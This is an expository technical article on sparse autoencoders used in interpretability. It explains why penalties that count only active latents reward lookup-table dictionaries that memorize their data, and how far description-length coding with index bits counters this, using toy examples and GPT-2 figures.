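# Lookup-table solutions in sparse dictionaries: why counting only active units rewards memorization, and what description length changes

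## Sparse autoencoders and the cost of a description

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few vectors from a long list, in the hope that each vector stands for something a person can name. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by studying its inner workings as well as its outputs. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call sparse autoencoders a standard tool and spend several pages describing how they fail.

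One source of trouble is the measure researchers use. The number of vectors in each sum is easy to count, and training keeps it low. But training does not limit how long the list of vectors is or how much information it would take to write the list down.

### Why not read the neurons?

Single neurons are poor units to study because many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. An observer who knows that such a neuron is active learns very little about the input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the vision model Inception v1, one neuron fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

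The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property that the network itself represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use one of these directions for each feature, and the resulting interference stays small as long as few features are present at once. Each neuron then helps represent many features. Barez and colleagues stress that for large language models this remains a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also appear when features do not outnumber neurons.

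Bricken and colleagues first tried to build models without superposition by forcing activity to be sparse during training, to the point where only one neuron could fire at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic. A toy case shows why. Suppose one neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally likely inputs, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and must otherwise guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The team therefore left the language model unchanged and looked for better units after training.

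### The autoencoder and its loss

The raw material is a large set of datapoints. A datapoint is one activation vector *x*, usually the *d* numbers that one layer of the network produces for one token (a word or a piece of a word). The working assumption is that each datapoint is roughly a weighted sum

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{D} z_i\, a_i$$

in which *b* is a fixed offset, each *a*ᵢ is a vector of length 1, and almost all of the weights *z*ᵢ are zero. The vectors *a*ᵢ are the atoms, and together they make up the dictionary. Its size *D* is normally much larger than *d*. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken's team trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 atoms. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, went up to 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.

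With that many atoms, countless different sums give the same *x*. Requiring most weights to be zero narrows the choice. Bricken and colleagues compare the task to compressed sensing, which recovers a long vector from a small number of measurements and works only because most of the vector's entries are zero.

The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder computes the weights from the datapoint, and the decoder rebuilds the datapoint from the weights:

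$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The *D* units whose values make up *z* are the latents. A latent is active when its value is above zero. The decoder then adds that latent's atom, a column of *W*dec, scaled by the value. Many papers call the latents "features", but Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) keep "latent" in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* because the method has to establish whether the latents coincide with the network's own features.

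Reconstruction error and L0 measure how well a dictionary does. Reconstruction error is the squared distance between *x* and its reconstruction, averaged over datapoints. Gao's team divides it by the error of always guessing the mean activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess. L0 is the average number of latents active per datapoint.

Ideally, training would minimize the error plus some multiple of L0. The difficulty is that L0 is a count. Training proceeds by small changes to the weights, and a small change almost always leaves a count where it was, so the procedure gets no hint about which way to move. The standard loss therefore substitutes the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute latent values:

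$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The coefficient λ sets how much error is worth accepting for less activity. The atoms have a fixed length because training could otherwise double every atom and halve every latent value, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

L1 is an imperfect replacement for L0 because the penalty falls whenever active latents get weaker, even if the same latents fire, so training biases all the values downward. Several variants avoid this. Gao and colleagues use TopK, in which the encoder keeps the *k* largest latent values and sets the rest to zero. L0 is then *k*, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of datapoints, so that a complicated datapoint can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold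 and penalizes L0 directly, using an approximate gradient because L0 doesn't provide a usable one. Barez and colleagues report that the plain L1 version now serves mainly as a baseline.

These methods all keep L0 low, but none has a loss term for the dictionary size, *D*. The researcher chooses *D* beforehand, and the loss adds no penalty for using a million atoms instead of a thousand. Gao and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to compare reconstruction errors fairly across dictionary sizes, because a larger dictionary lets more information through the same number of active latents.

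### Why count active latents at all?

Bricken and colleagues want a decomposition in which people can describe when each latent fires and what it does later in the network, and in which the latents together account for much of what the layer does. The first requirement is hard to put into a loss. As Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) point out in *Interpretability as Compression*, ratings of interpretability, whether from people or automated methods, are not differentiable at training time and are often too slow to collect. Bricken's autoencoders trained on 8 billion datapoints, too many for human raters to keep up with, so researchers use L0, the number of active latents, as a proxy.

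Sparsity is a reasonable stand-in. A sum of thirty terms is easier to read than a sum of thirty thousand, and if the network's features are sparse, a sparse sum is more likely to recover them. This often seems to work. For example, one latent in Bricken's dictionary fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is high.

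Still, a lower L0 does not reliably make latents more interpretable. Shi and colleagues describe the gated autoencoder, a variant that computes whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. At many places in a network, it matches the fidelity of the older design with only about half the L0, yet human raters in a blinded comparison found the two designs' latents about equally interpretable. Gao and colleagues got mixed results from changing L0 itself. Raising it made latents harder to explain by simple token patterns, but it improved the match between latents and a set of known concepts and made the effects of removing single latents more concentrated. Because a lower L0 is better on some of these measures and worse on others, it is a questionable proxy for all of them.

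### Codebooks and description length

An alternative is to add up everything an explanation needs, including the list of atoms. Suppose a lighthouse keeper has to send 1,000 reports to the mainland, each 50 characters long at 8 bits per character. Each report takes 400 bits to send in full, so all 1,000 take 400,000 bits. If the keeper only ever uses eight different reports, he can instead send a codebook with the eight texts, which takes 3,200 bits, and then a 3-bit number for each report, which takes another 3,000. The total is 6,200 bits.

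Statisticians call this a two-part code. The first part describes the model, the second encodes the data using that model, and their total length is the description length.

Suppose all 1,000 reports are different. The keeper can still write a codebook with 1,000 entries and replace each report with a 10-bit number. But the codebook takes 400,000 bits, so the total is 410,000 bits, more than the reports take without a codebook. Someone who counted only the daily numbers would see each report shrink from 400 bits to 10 and wrongly conclude that the scheme saves space.

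Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, made description length a rule for choosing models. The number of digits it takes to write down a series of observations depends on the model one assumes, so one should choose the model that makes the description shortest. This is the minimum description length principle. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the two-part version: among the candidate hypotheses *H*, pick the one that minimizes

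$$L(H) + L(\text{data} \mid H)$$

where *L*(*H*) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and *L*(data | *H*) is the number that describe the data once the receiver has the hypothesis.

The idea behind it is that finding a regularity in data amounts to compressing the data. A string of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001 throughout can be printed by a one-line program. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the string. Grünwald also uses the example of fitting a curve. A polynomial of degree at most *n* − 1 can pass through any *n* points with distinct horizontal positions, so describing the data takes almost no bits once the curve is given. But the curve has *n* coefficients, and describing them takes about as many bits as describing the points, because the coefficients store the same data in another form.

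Grünwald acknowledges a weakness in the principle. *L*(*H*) depends on the code chosen for hypotheses, so the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. For a dictionary, someone has to decide, among other things, how many bits to use for each coordinate of an atom.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the two-part code to sparse autoencoders. The sender transmits the latent values for every datapoint and, once, the decoder that turns them back into activations. The rebuilt activations are only approximate, so Ayonrinde and colleagues set an error tolerance and look for the autoencoder with the shortest description that stays within it. Their message describes a single layer. Explaining a computation also requires a circuit, which is a graph of components or features and the flow of information between them. The circuit's description length is added to those of the latents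 and the decoder.

| Cost | What it pays for | How often | In the usual loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation bits | which latents are active (the index bits) and how strongly | for every datapoint | only through the number or size of active latents |
| Dictionary bits | the atoms | once | no |
| Connection bits | which latents in one layer feed which latents in the next, and with what weight | once, if the connections are fixed | no |

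The connections between latents can be defined precisely. Shi and colleagues describe the transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what part of the network computes instead of copying its activations. The direct influence of a latent in one transcoder on a latent in a later one is the first latent's value times a fixed number, calculated from the transcoders' weights. Connection bits would have to encode fixed numbers like this one.

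A short description is not necessarily easy to interpret. Bricken and colleagues tried judging their dictionaries by the total information in the autoencoder and the data before settling on other measures. This total did not generally track either interpretability or sparsity. Runs with an L0 in the hundreds and a low error could score better than much sparser runs with a higher error. A fixed error tolerance rules out that tradeoff, but it doesn't guarantee that the dictionary with the shortest description is the one people understand best. Description length can still penalize things that L0 ignores.

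That may matter for two patterns that researchers see in trained autoencoders. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent from a smaller dictionary. For example, a latent for investment banks and another for river banks may replace a single latent for "bank". In feature absorption, a general latent does not activate where a more specific latent activates and also represents the general meaning. For example, a latent for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific latent already represents its first letter.

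The extreme case is a dictionary with one latent for every datapoint. Its L0 is 1, but like the keeper's thousand-entry codebook, it captures no regularity in the data. Which of these costs must we count before a dictionary that memorizes its data stops scoring best?

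## Why one latent per datapoint wins when only active units are counted

A dictionary with one latent per datapoint works as a lookup table, in which no latent is ever reused. Its opposite is a compositional dictionary, whose latents recur in many combinations across datapoints. Researchers hope for a compositional dictionary, because a latent that recurs can stand for something the datapoints have in common. Yet no dictionary has a lower loss than the best lookup table when four premises hold:

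1. The cost of describing a datapoint is the number of latents active on it, or the sum of their values.
2. Dictionary size is free. There can be as many atoms as datapoints, and an extra atom costs nothing.
3. Reconstruction error counts only on the datapoints that the dictionary stores.
4. For every datapoint, the encoder can activate that datapoint's own latent and no other.

### The proof

Let *y* = *x* − *b* be the part of a datapoint *x* that the atoms must reconstruct, and suppose *y* ≠ 0. If no latent is active, the decoder outputs *b* and the squared error is ‖*y*‖², so exact reconstruction requires at least one active latent. The lookup table uses exactly one, with atom *y*/‖*y*‖ and value ‖*y*‖, so no dictionary that reconstructs such data exactly has a lower L0.

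For the L1 penalty, the proof uses the triangle inequality: a straight line is never longer than a route with detours. Suppose some set of active latents rebuilds *y* exactly. Since every atom has length 1,

$$\lVert y \rVert = \Big\lVert \sum_i z_i a_i \Big\rVert \le \sum_i z_i \lVert a_i \rVert = \sum_i z_i$$

The summed values are at least the length of *y*, and they equal it only if all the active atoms point the same way. One atom aligned with *y* reaches that minimum.

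Training accepts some error in exchange for less activity, but the argument holds even without exact reconstruction. In any dictionary, the atoms active for a datapoint add a vector to *b*, and a single atom pointing in the direction of that vector can replace them. The output and error stay the same, and neither the number of active latents nor the sum of their values increases. Doing this for every datapoint turns any dictionary into a lookup table that is at least as good. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, uses this replacement to explain why splitting continues as dictionaries get wider.

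The result is older than sparse autoencoders. Bach, Mairal and Ponce (2008), in *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations*, made dictionary learning convex by removing the limit on the number of atoms, so every local minimum is also a global one. With an L1 penalty, however, the problem had a solution in which the atoms were copies of the datapoints and each datapoint had one nonzero coefficient. They call such dictionaries trivial.

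The best lookup table under L1 is slightly inaccurate. If the latent for *y* has value *t*, the loss on that datapoint is (‖*y*‖ − *t*)² + λ*t*, which is smallest at *t* = ‖*y*‖ − λ/2. Each reconstruction therefore falls short by λ/2, and a datapoint within λ/2 of *b* gets no latent.

The table needs only one atom per ray starting at the offset *b*, because datapoints on the same ray can share an atom and differ only in how strongly it is active. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross on a plane, only four latents were ever active, one for each arm. In a table with almost no error, the total penalty is proportional to the summed distance from *b* to the datapoints, so *b* sat at the centre of the cross, where that sum is smallest.

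### Ten colours and ten shapes

A made-up example shows the drawback of the lower loss. Suppose each datapoint represents a picture with one of 10 colours and one of 10 shapes. Each colour and shape has its own vector of length 1, all 20 vectors are at right angles to one another, and a datapoint is the sum of its colour and shape vectors. Let *b* be zero.

The compositional dictionary has 20 atoms. A red circle activates the latents for "red" and "circle", each with value 1, so L0 is 2 and the L1 penalty is 2λ. The lookup table has 100 atoms, one for each combination of color and shape. The red circle's vector is the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1, so the latent for that combination has value √2. L0 falls from 2 to 1, and the L1 penalty falls from 2λ to about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries can reconstruct every picture exactly, and the loss doesn't penalize the table's 80 extra atoms.

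But the table has no latent for red. Someone who wants to know how the network handles red pictures has to find ten separate latents, for red circles, red squares and so on. The information about red is still present in the overlap between atoms, such as those for "red circle" and "red square", which have a cosine of ½. But recovering "red" from them would require decomposing the atoms further, and the dictionary was meant to provide that decomposition.

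### Getting there one atom at a time

A jump from 20 atoms to 100 may look like something training would never stumble on. It doesn't have to happen in one jump. Suppose the pictures have six independent factors (colour, shape, size and so on), each with 10 equally likely values, and let the 60 vectors again be at right angles. There are a million possible pictures. A dictionary can give latents to single values, or to combinations of values from two, three or all six factors:

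| Each latent stands for | Atoms | L0 | Summed values (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one value | 60 | 6 | 6.00 |
| a combination of two | 300 | 3 | 4.24 |
| a combination of three | 2,000 | 2 | 3.46 |
| a whole picture | 1,000,000 | 1 | 2.45 |

All four dictionaries can reconstruct every picture exactly, and each has a lower L0 and a lower L1 than the one above it. The first 240 extra atoms reduce the number of active latents per picture by three, the next 1,700 reduce it by one, and the last 998,000 reduce it by one more.

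The steps can be much smaller than those between the rows of the table. Suppose one atom for "red circle" is added to the 60 and used whenever red and circle occur together. That happens in one picture out of 100, so L0 falls from 6 to 5.99. Every further atom for a common combination lowers L0 a little more. If combinations differ in frequency, the most common ones are worth storing first.

Adding a latent can lower the loss even if it is active on only one datapoint. Let *r* be the error vector left over on that datapoint. A new latent whose atom points along *r*, with a small value *t*, reduces the squared error by about 2*t*‖*r*‖ and adds λ*t* to the penalty. It therefore lowers the loss whenever ‖*r*‖ is greater than λ/2, regardless of the other datapoints. Dorrell derives this test and shows that a locally optimal dictionary is globally optimal if no datapoint has a leftover error larger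 than λ/2.

Gradient descent may not find these gains, because the proofs describe where the loss is lowest and a training run may stop well before that point. Bach and colleagues warn that a direct search over atoms and coefficients can get stuck in local minima even with a very large dictionary. Dorrell's proof of convexity requires *N*(*N* + 1)/2 latents for *N* datapoints, a setting he calls unrealistic. For the 8 billion datapoints of Bricken's team, that would be about 3 × 10¹⁹ latents. Real autoencoders also leave some latents unused. As Ayonrinde and colleagues note, Gao's team found that the number of dead latents, which never activate, starts to rise beyond some dictionary size.

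### Does the loss reward using fewer latents?

The cost premise holds for L1 and JumpReLU, which penalize activity directly.

TopK's loss is the reconstruction error alone, so using fewer than *k* latents for a datapoint does not lower it. In the six-factor example with *k* = 6, the 60-atom dictionary and the million-atom table both have zero error. With *k* = 2, the 60-atom dictionary can cover only two of the six factors and leaves two thirds of the squared length unexplained, whereas the 2,000-atom dictionary still reconstructs everything. TopK thus favours combined latents only when *k* is too small for the separate ones.

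When a datapoint contains both a general feature and something more specific, an autoencoder can represent it with two latents, one for each component, or with a single latent for the whole sum. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that L1 and TopK both strictly favour the single latent when the reconstruction is equally good. For L1, this again follows from the triangle inequality. For TopK, using a single latent frees one of the *k* places, which helps only if there is something else left to reconstruct.

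In practice, there is usually some reconstruction error left to reduce. An open-source GPT-2 autoencoder that Ayonrinde and colleagues use as a typical case has about 65 active latents per token and explains 93% of the variance, leaving 7% that better use of those latents could reduce. This suggests that exact reconstruction within a modest budget of active latents is rare, although it is not evidence about TopK in particular. BatchTopK makes it even more valuable to use fewer latents on one datapoint, because other datapoints in the batch can use the spare ones.

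The assumption of equally good reconstruction also doesn't always hold. A latent has one fixed atom, so a merged latent can replace two separate ones exactly only if their values are always in the same proportion. If red varies in strength while the circle doesn't, each mixture lies on a different ray and needs its own merged atom, whereas the compositional dictionary can represent them all with just "red" and "circle". Merging combinations that vary continuously therefore takes many latents, which is a disadvantage if the number of latents is limited.

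One can also change the penalty to reward reuse. L1 adds up the values on each datapoint separately, so the penalty is the same whether two datapoints share a latent or use separate ones. Suppose instead that the penalty on a latent is the square root of the sum of its squared values across datapoints. The total penalty is then √2 for two datapoints that activate the same latent with value 1, and 2 if they use separate latents. Bach and colleagues show that with this penalty alone, the dictionary never needs more atoms than the data have dimensions, but sparsity is lost, so they combine it with L1. Jin and colleagues apply the same kind of penalty across a training batch, but only to latents with similar atoms, to avoid merging unrelated ones.

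### A fixed number of latents

In practice, the researcher's choice of dictionary size limits how large a lookup table can be. Even the largest dictionary that Bricken's team trained had only one latent for about every 61,000 datapoints, so a complete lookup table would not fit unless the data lay on very few rays.

Work on dictionary learning has long included a limit on the number of atoms as part of the problem definition. *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (2014) points out that the task becomes trivial if there can be as many atoms as samples, because the samples themselves can be used as atoms. The same is true if the method tolerates some error or allows at most *k* active atoms. The paper adds that requiring fewer atoms than samples is hardly a restriction, because training sets are usually large.

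Still, a cap on the number of latents doesn't penalize each one used. In the six-factor example, a limit of 2,000 rules out the million-atom table. But 60 atoms would be enough, and there is no penalty for using the other 1,940. The dictionary with the lower L0 uses all 2,000 for combinations of three values and has no latent for "red" or "circle". The cap limits how far memorization can go, but L0 still falls with each step up to that point. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe the same tendency when a researcher chooses the width: selecting for low L0 pushes the dictionary size up until L0 reaches 1.

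### Data the dictionary has not stored

The most natural objection to a lookup table is that it should fail on new data. Suppose the training set contains 90 of the 100 coloured shapes, including every colour and every shape. The compositional dictionary learns its 20 atoms from these and reconstructs the other 10 pictures exactly. The lookup table has no atom for those 10. If each of its latents responds only to its own picture, none of them fires and the reconstruction is *b*, no better than giving no description. Even if the encoder picks the closest stored atom, which shares the colour or the shape but not both, the reconstruction loses three quarters of the squared length.

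Measuring the error on held-out data, which the autoencoder did not see in training, removes the table's advantage here only because some combinations are missing from the training set. If the training set contains all 100 pictures, a held-out red circle is identical to one the table has already stored, so the table reconstructs it perfectly. The same is true of the million pictures with six factors. A training set of a million random draws would miss about 37% of the possible pictures. In a training set of 8 billion, each picture would appear about 8,000 times, and a million-atom table would pass a held-out test.

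Real activations don't repeat this neatly, because a token's activation vector also depends on the text before it. To cover everything GPT-2 could produce on sequences of 128 tokens, Ayonrinde and colleagues count one atom for each possible sequence. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that number has 602 digits, so no lookup table can be complete for language. A lookup table may still do well on text that resembles what it has stored. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare very sparse, very wide dictionaries to the *k*-nearest-neighbour method, which handles a new input by looking up the most similar stored examples.

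Their experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, suggests that held-out error alone is a weak safeguard against memorization. They trained autoencoders of different widths and sparsities, stopped runs early when they began to overfit, and compared those with the same error on test images. In the widest and sparsest autoencoders, the latents looked close to whole digits, much like samples from the dataset. Because the test errors were equal, they gave no reason to prefer an autoencoder whose latents were reusable pen strokes. Digits are a favourable case for memorization, because a 3 in the test set often looks much like one in the training set.

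Some evidence also suggests that real language-model autoencoders closely fit the particular data they were trained on. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary can't contain a latent that fires only when some other latent is firing. He tested this condition on an autoencoder trained on GPT-2's activations for ordinary web text. Among about 3,700 sufficiently active latents, he found no pair that violated it, and none on English Wikipedia either, but he did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. These results make arguments about the optimum relevant to autoencoders that people actually train, and they show that the optimum is specific to the training data. Passing the test doesn't prove that a dictionary is optimal, let alone that it is a lookup table.

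### Can the encoder single out a datapoint?

In the proof, we could choose the latent values freely for each datapoint, but an autoencoder has to compute them with its encoder, which applies a ReLU to a weighted sum plus a constant. Dorrell also studies dictionaries with freely chosen values, so his optimum is a bound on what an ordinary encoder can achieve.

This encoder can implement the lookup table when all datapoints are equally far from *b*. If the encoder weights for each latent point towards its datapoint, the weighted sum is largest on that datapoint and smaller on all the others, because they point in other directions. A threshold between the largest and the second-largest sum then leaves the latent active on one datapoint only. In the colour-and-shape example, the sum for the "red circle" latent is 1.41 on a red circle, 0.71 on any picture that shares only the colour or only the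 shape, and 0 on the rest. Subtracting 0.71, applying the ReLU and doubling the result gives the latent the value the lookup table requires, which is 1.41 on red circles and 0 on everything else.

This scheme can fail when datapoints have different lengths. Suppose a faint red circle has a vector half that of the bright one, and a blank picture has a zero vector. For any latent, the weighted sum plus the constant for the faint circle is exactly halfway between the values for the other two. If it is positive, at least one of the others must be positive too, so no ReLU latent can fire on the faint circle alone. The same holds for any datapoint that is a weighted average of others. The faint circle can't share the bright circle's latent either, because that latent's value on the faint circle is zero after subtracting the threshold. A standard encoder therefore can't represent some datapoints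 with one latent each.

TopK with *k* = 1 avoids the problem. If the encoder weights equal the atoms and there is no added constant, the largest weighted sum always belongs to the atom that points in the datapoint's direction, whatever the datapoint's length. That sum equals the datapoint's length, so the reconstruction is exact. TopK does not reward using fewer than *k* latents, but when *k* is 1 its encoder can implement a complete lookup table, with faint and bright circles sharing an atom.

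### The exchange between Sharkey and Erik

Interpretability researchers encountered the lookup-table problem in an online discussion in 2024. In his research agenda, *Sparsify* (2024), Lee Sharkey, one of Ayonrinde's co-authors, had described the field's aim as finding the best tradeoff between a description's accuracy and its length. He argued that the sparsity penalty trains an autoencoder towards shorter descriptions because fewer latents are active on each datapoint.

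A commenter named Erik objected that this wasn't obvious. Sparse autoencoders have fewer active latents, but they have more latents in total and reconstruct the input imperfectly. The description of each input arguably gets shorter, but he doubted that any formal version of this claim would capture what researchers want. With enough latents, just one could be active at a time, and he wrote that "clearly that's not helpful".

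Sharkey agreed that such a dictionary is possible but bad. He replied that we should describe the network together with a dataset. With one latent per datapoint, the description grows in proportion to the number of datapoints. If the description instead uses regularities in how the network treats its inputs, a new datapoint may be a new combination of parts the description already contains, so the description grows more slowly.

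Erik then pointed out a gap in this answer, which is that a list of the parts active on each datapoint also grows in proportion to the dataset, whichever parts one uses, unless one compresses the list. Sharkey accepted this. Erik remained unsure which parts a description should be allowed to use, and he had suggested counting a circuit's edges as one possible measure.

His point narrows the lookup table's waste to the number of atoms it stores. After 10,000 random pictures with six factors, both dictionaries need 10,000 entries to record which latents were active. The compositional dictionary still has 60 atoms, while the lookup table has nearly 10,000 and adds another for almost every new picture. Sharkey's objection to the table therefore depends on counting atoms, which the sparsity penalty he was defending doesn't do.

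## What charging for the index of a latent does and does not block

Erik's last point was that any dictionary requires a record of which latents are active on each datapoint. Ayonrinde and colleagues count the length of that record, in bits, as part of the description length. Their formula penalizes very wide dictionaries, but not nearly enough to rule out a lookup table.

### The cost of one active latent

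The sender and receiver both have a dictionary of *D* atoms, numbered from 1 to *D*. To describe a datapoint, the sender lists the active latents and gives the number and the value of each. Since *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities, the number takes log₂ *D* bits. If the value takes another *B* bits, the activation bits per datapoint come to about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Ayonrinde and colleagues call this an upper bound, since a sender who knows how often each latent fires can give the common ones shorter codes, much as Morse code uses a single dot for E. The order of the list also carries no information, so a code that ignores it saves log₂ 65!, or about 302 bits, for a list of 65 latents. However, the formula omits the few bits needed to state how many latents are on the list.

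Under L0 alone, any drop in the number of active latents justifies adding any number of atoms. With the index term, L0 must fall enough to offset the longer indices. The GPT-2 autoencoder from the previous section has about 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. At 7 bits per value, each active latent takes 21.6 bits to encode. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit to every index, so the code gets shorter only if L0 falls below about 62. With 16 million atoms, L0 would have to fall below about 45.

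The index term also favours dictionaries that switch on several directions with one index. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) group directions into blocks, so that a block can represent a property with more than one dimension, such as the position along a curve. If 25,000 directions form 6,250 blocks of four, an index takes 12.6 bits and covers four values. Indexing four separate latents would take 58.4 bits. On the vision model DINOv3, all three of their block designs described activations more compactly than ordinary sparse autoencoders did, and the concepts they recovered typically had two to four dimensions.

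### Bits per token for GPT-2

Ayonrinde and colleagues use the formula to compare the GPT-2 autoencoder with two extremes. The autoencoder needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits per token, of which about 950 are index bits. At the dense extreme, the sender skips the autoencoder and transmits all 768 numbers in GPT-2's activation vector, which requires no indices but takes 5,376 bits at 7 bits per number. The sparse extreme is the lookup table of all possible 128-token sequences, for which they give 13,993 bits.

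The last figure doesn't follow from the formula. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the index takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or 1,999 bits. The value of the one active latent adds 7 bits, for a total of 2,006. When a reader questioned the published number, one of the researchers confirmed that they had multiplied 1,999 by 7, and pointed out that 1,999 bits is still more than the autoencoder's 1,405. The ranking doesn't change, but the lookup table's code is about 1.4 times as long as the autoencoder's, rather than ten times as published.

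The dense figure uses seven bits per value, which leaves out the sign. Latent values are never negative, but GPT-2's activations can be, and a sign bit brings the total to 6,144. More importantly, the autoencoder explains only 93% of the variance, whereas the two extremes are lossless. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison slightly unfair, but the problem may be larger than that. By Shannon's formula, numbers with a Gaussian distribution, the hardest kind to compress at a given variance, need ½ log₂ (1/0.07), or 1.9 bits each, if the error is 7% of the variance. An ideal code could therefore send all 768 numbers at the autoencoder's accuracy in at most about 1,470 bits. Much of the gap between 5,376 and 1,405 could come from the difference in accuracy.

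For memorization, however, the assumption that matters most is the size of the lookup table. Memorizing a dataset doesn't take an atom for every possible sequence, only one for each datapoint in it. This autoencoder trained on 300 million tokens. An index into a list of 300 million takes about 28 bits:

| Description of one token | Active values | Index bits | Value bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
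| Sparse autoencoder, 25,000 latents | 65 | 950 | 455 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 | 0 | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| Lookup table of all 128-token sequences | 1 | 1,999 | 7 | 2,006 |
| Lookup table of 300 million training tokens | 1 | 28 | 7 | 35 |

The lookup table reproduces the training data exactly, with a code one fortieth as long as the autoencoder's. A larger dataset barely lengthens the table's code, because the index grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. An index into the 8 billion datapoints that Bricken's team used would take 33 bits. For the table's code to be as long as the autoencoder's, the number of entries would need to have 421 digits. Charging for the index can therefore rule out a dictionary that stores everything the network might produce, but not one that stores all the data the researcher has collected.

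### Every exact code has the same entropy

Thirty-five bits are too few to encode a vector of 768 numbers, but they are enough here because the receiver's dictionary already contains the vector and the message only has to identify it.

Shannon showed that the average length of such a message can't be less than the entropy of the data, which is the average of log₂ (1/*p*), where *p* is the probability of each datapoint. For the million equally likely six-factor pictures, the entropy is log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits.

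If every picture has its own pattern of latent values, each pattern is exactly as probable as its picture, so the patterns have the same entropy as the pictures. A sender can use a joint code, which assigns one codeword to each whole pattern and gives shorter codewords to more common patterns. This code needs 19.9 bits on average with either the 60-atom dictionary or the million-atom lookup table, so its activation bits don't favour either dictionary.

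Allowing some error does not help the compositional dictionary either. The previous section replaced all the atoms active on a datapoint with a single atom that gives the same output. Before this replacement, several patterns might have given the same output, and the sender would have used bits to distinguish between them. Afterwards, each output has exactly one pattern, so the lookup table's entropy is the same or lower.

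Activation bits can penalize memorization only if the sender must use a suboptimal code. Whether they do depends on which code the researcher imposes and why.

### Coding each latent separately

Ayonrinde and colleagues impose independent coding, in which the sender encodes each latent's activity by itself and ignores any correlation with the others. A latent that is simply on or off, and is on for a fraction *p* of datapoints, then costs

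$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

bits per datapoint, and the activation bits are the sum of these entropies over the whole dictionary.

Their reason is a property they call independent additivity. An explanation has this property if several active latents can be explained together by explaining each one separately and adding up the results. In their example, "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" combine into "the big blue bouncy ball". Without this property, a person would have to learn what each latent means alongside every other. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has 312 million pairs, not counting larger groups. If the full explanation is the separate explanations placed one after another, its length is the sum of their lengths.

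This is a good argument for a decoder that adds atoms together. It is weaker when applied to codes, because a joint code changes only how the sender transmits the latents and leaves the atoms and their meanings the same. One can still defend independent coding on the grounds that description length should measure what a person has to take in, and people interpret latents one at a time. But Ayonrinde and colleagues don't stick strictly to independent coding, since they also propose dictionaries in which the sender encodes "bird" only when "animal" is active.

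Independent additivity doesn't exclude a lookup table either. In a lookup table, only one latent is active at a time, so the explanation of the whole is just the explanation of that latent.

The six-factor pictures make it possible to compare the codes directly. Every latent in this example has a fixed value when it is active, so there are no value bits:

| Each latent stands for | Atoms | L0 × log₂ *D* | Independent coding | Joint code |
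|---|---|---|---|---|
| one value | 60 | 35.4 | 28.1 | 19.9 |
| a combination of two | 300 | 24.7 | 24.2 | 19.9 |
| a combination of three | 2,000 | 21.9 | 22.8 | 19.9 |
| a whole picture | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 21.4 | 19.9 |

Both the formula and independent coding give the lookup table the shortest code, so they produce the same ranking as L0. The formula gives a lower value than independent coding in the last two rows because it assumes that the receiver knows how many latents to expect. Independent coding is wasteful here because every picture has exactly one colour. Once the receiver knows that "red" is active, the other nine colour latents must be inactive, but the sender still uses bits to encode them. Merging latents reduces this waste.

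The index cost discourages the first step towards the lookup table. Adding a single atom for "red circle" to the original 60 lowers L0 a little, but the code length under independent coding rises from 28.14 to 28.16 bits. A procedure that added one atom at a time and kept it only if the code got shorter would reject this atom, even though the full set of 300 pair atoms has a shorter code than the original 60.

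Independent coding can also favour the compositional dictionary. Suppose each datapoint has 20 independent yes-or-no properties, each present half the time. A dictionary with one latent per property needs 20 bits per datapoint, which is exactly the entropy because the properties are independent. A lookup table with about a million latents needs 21.44 bits.

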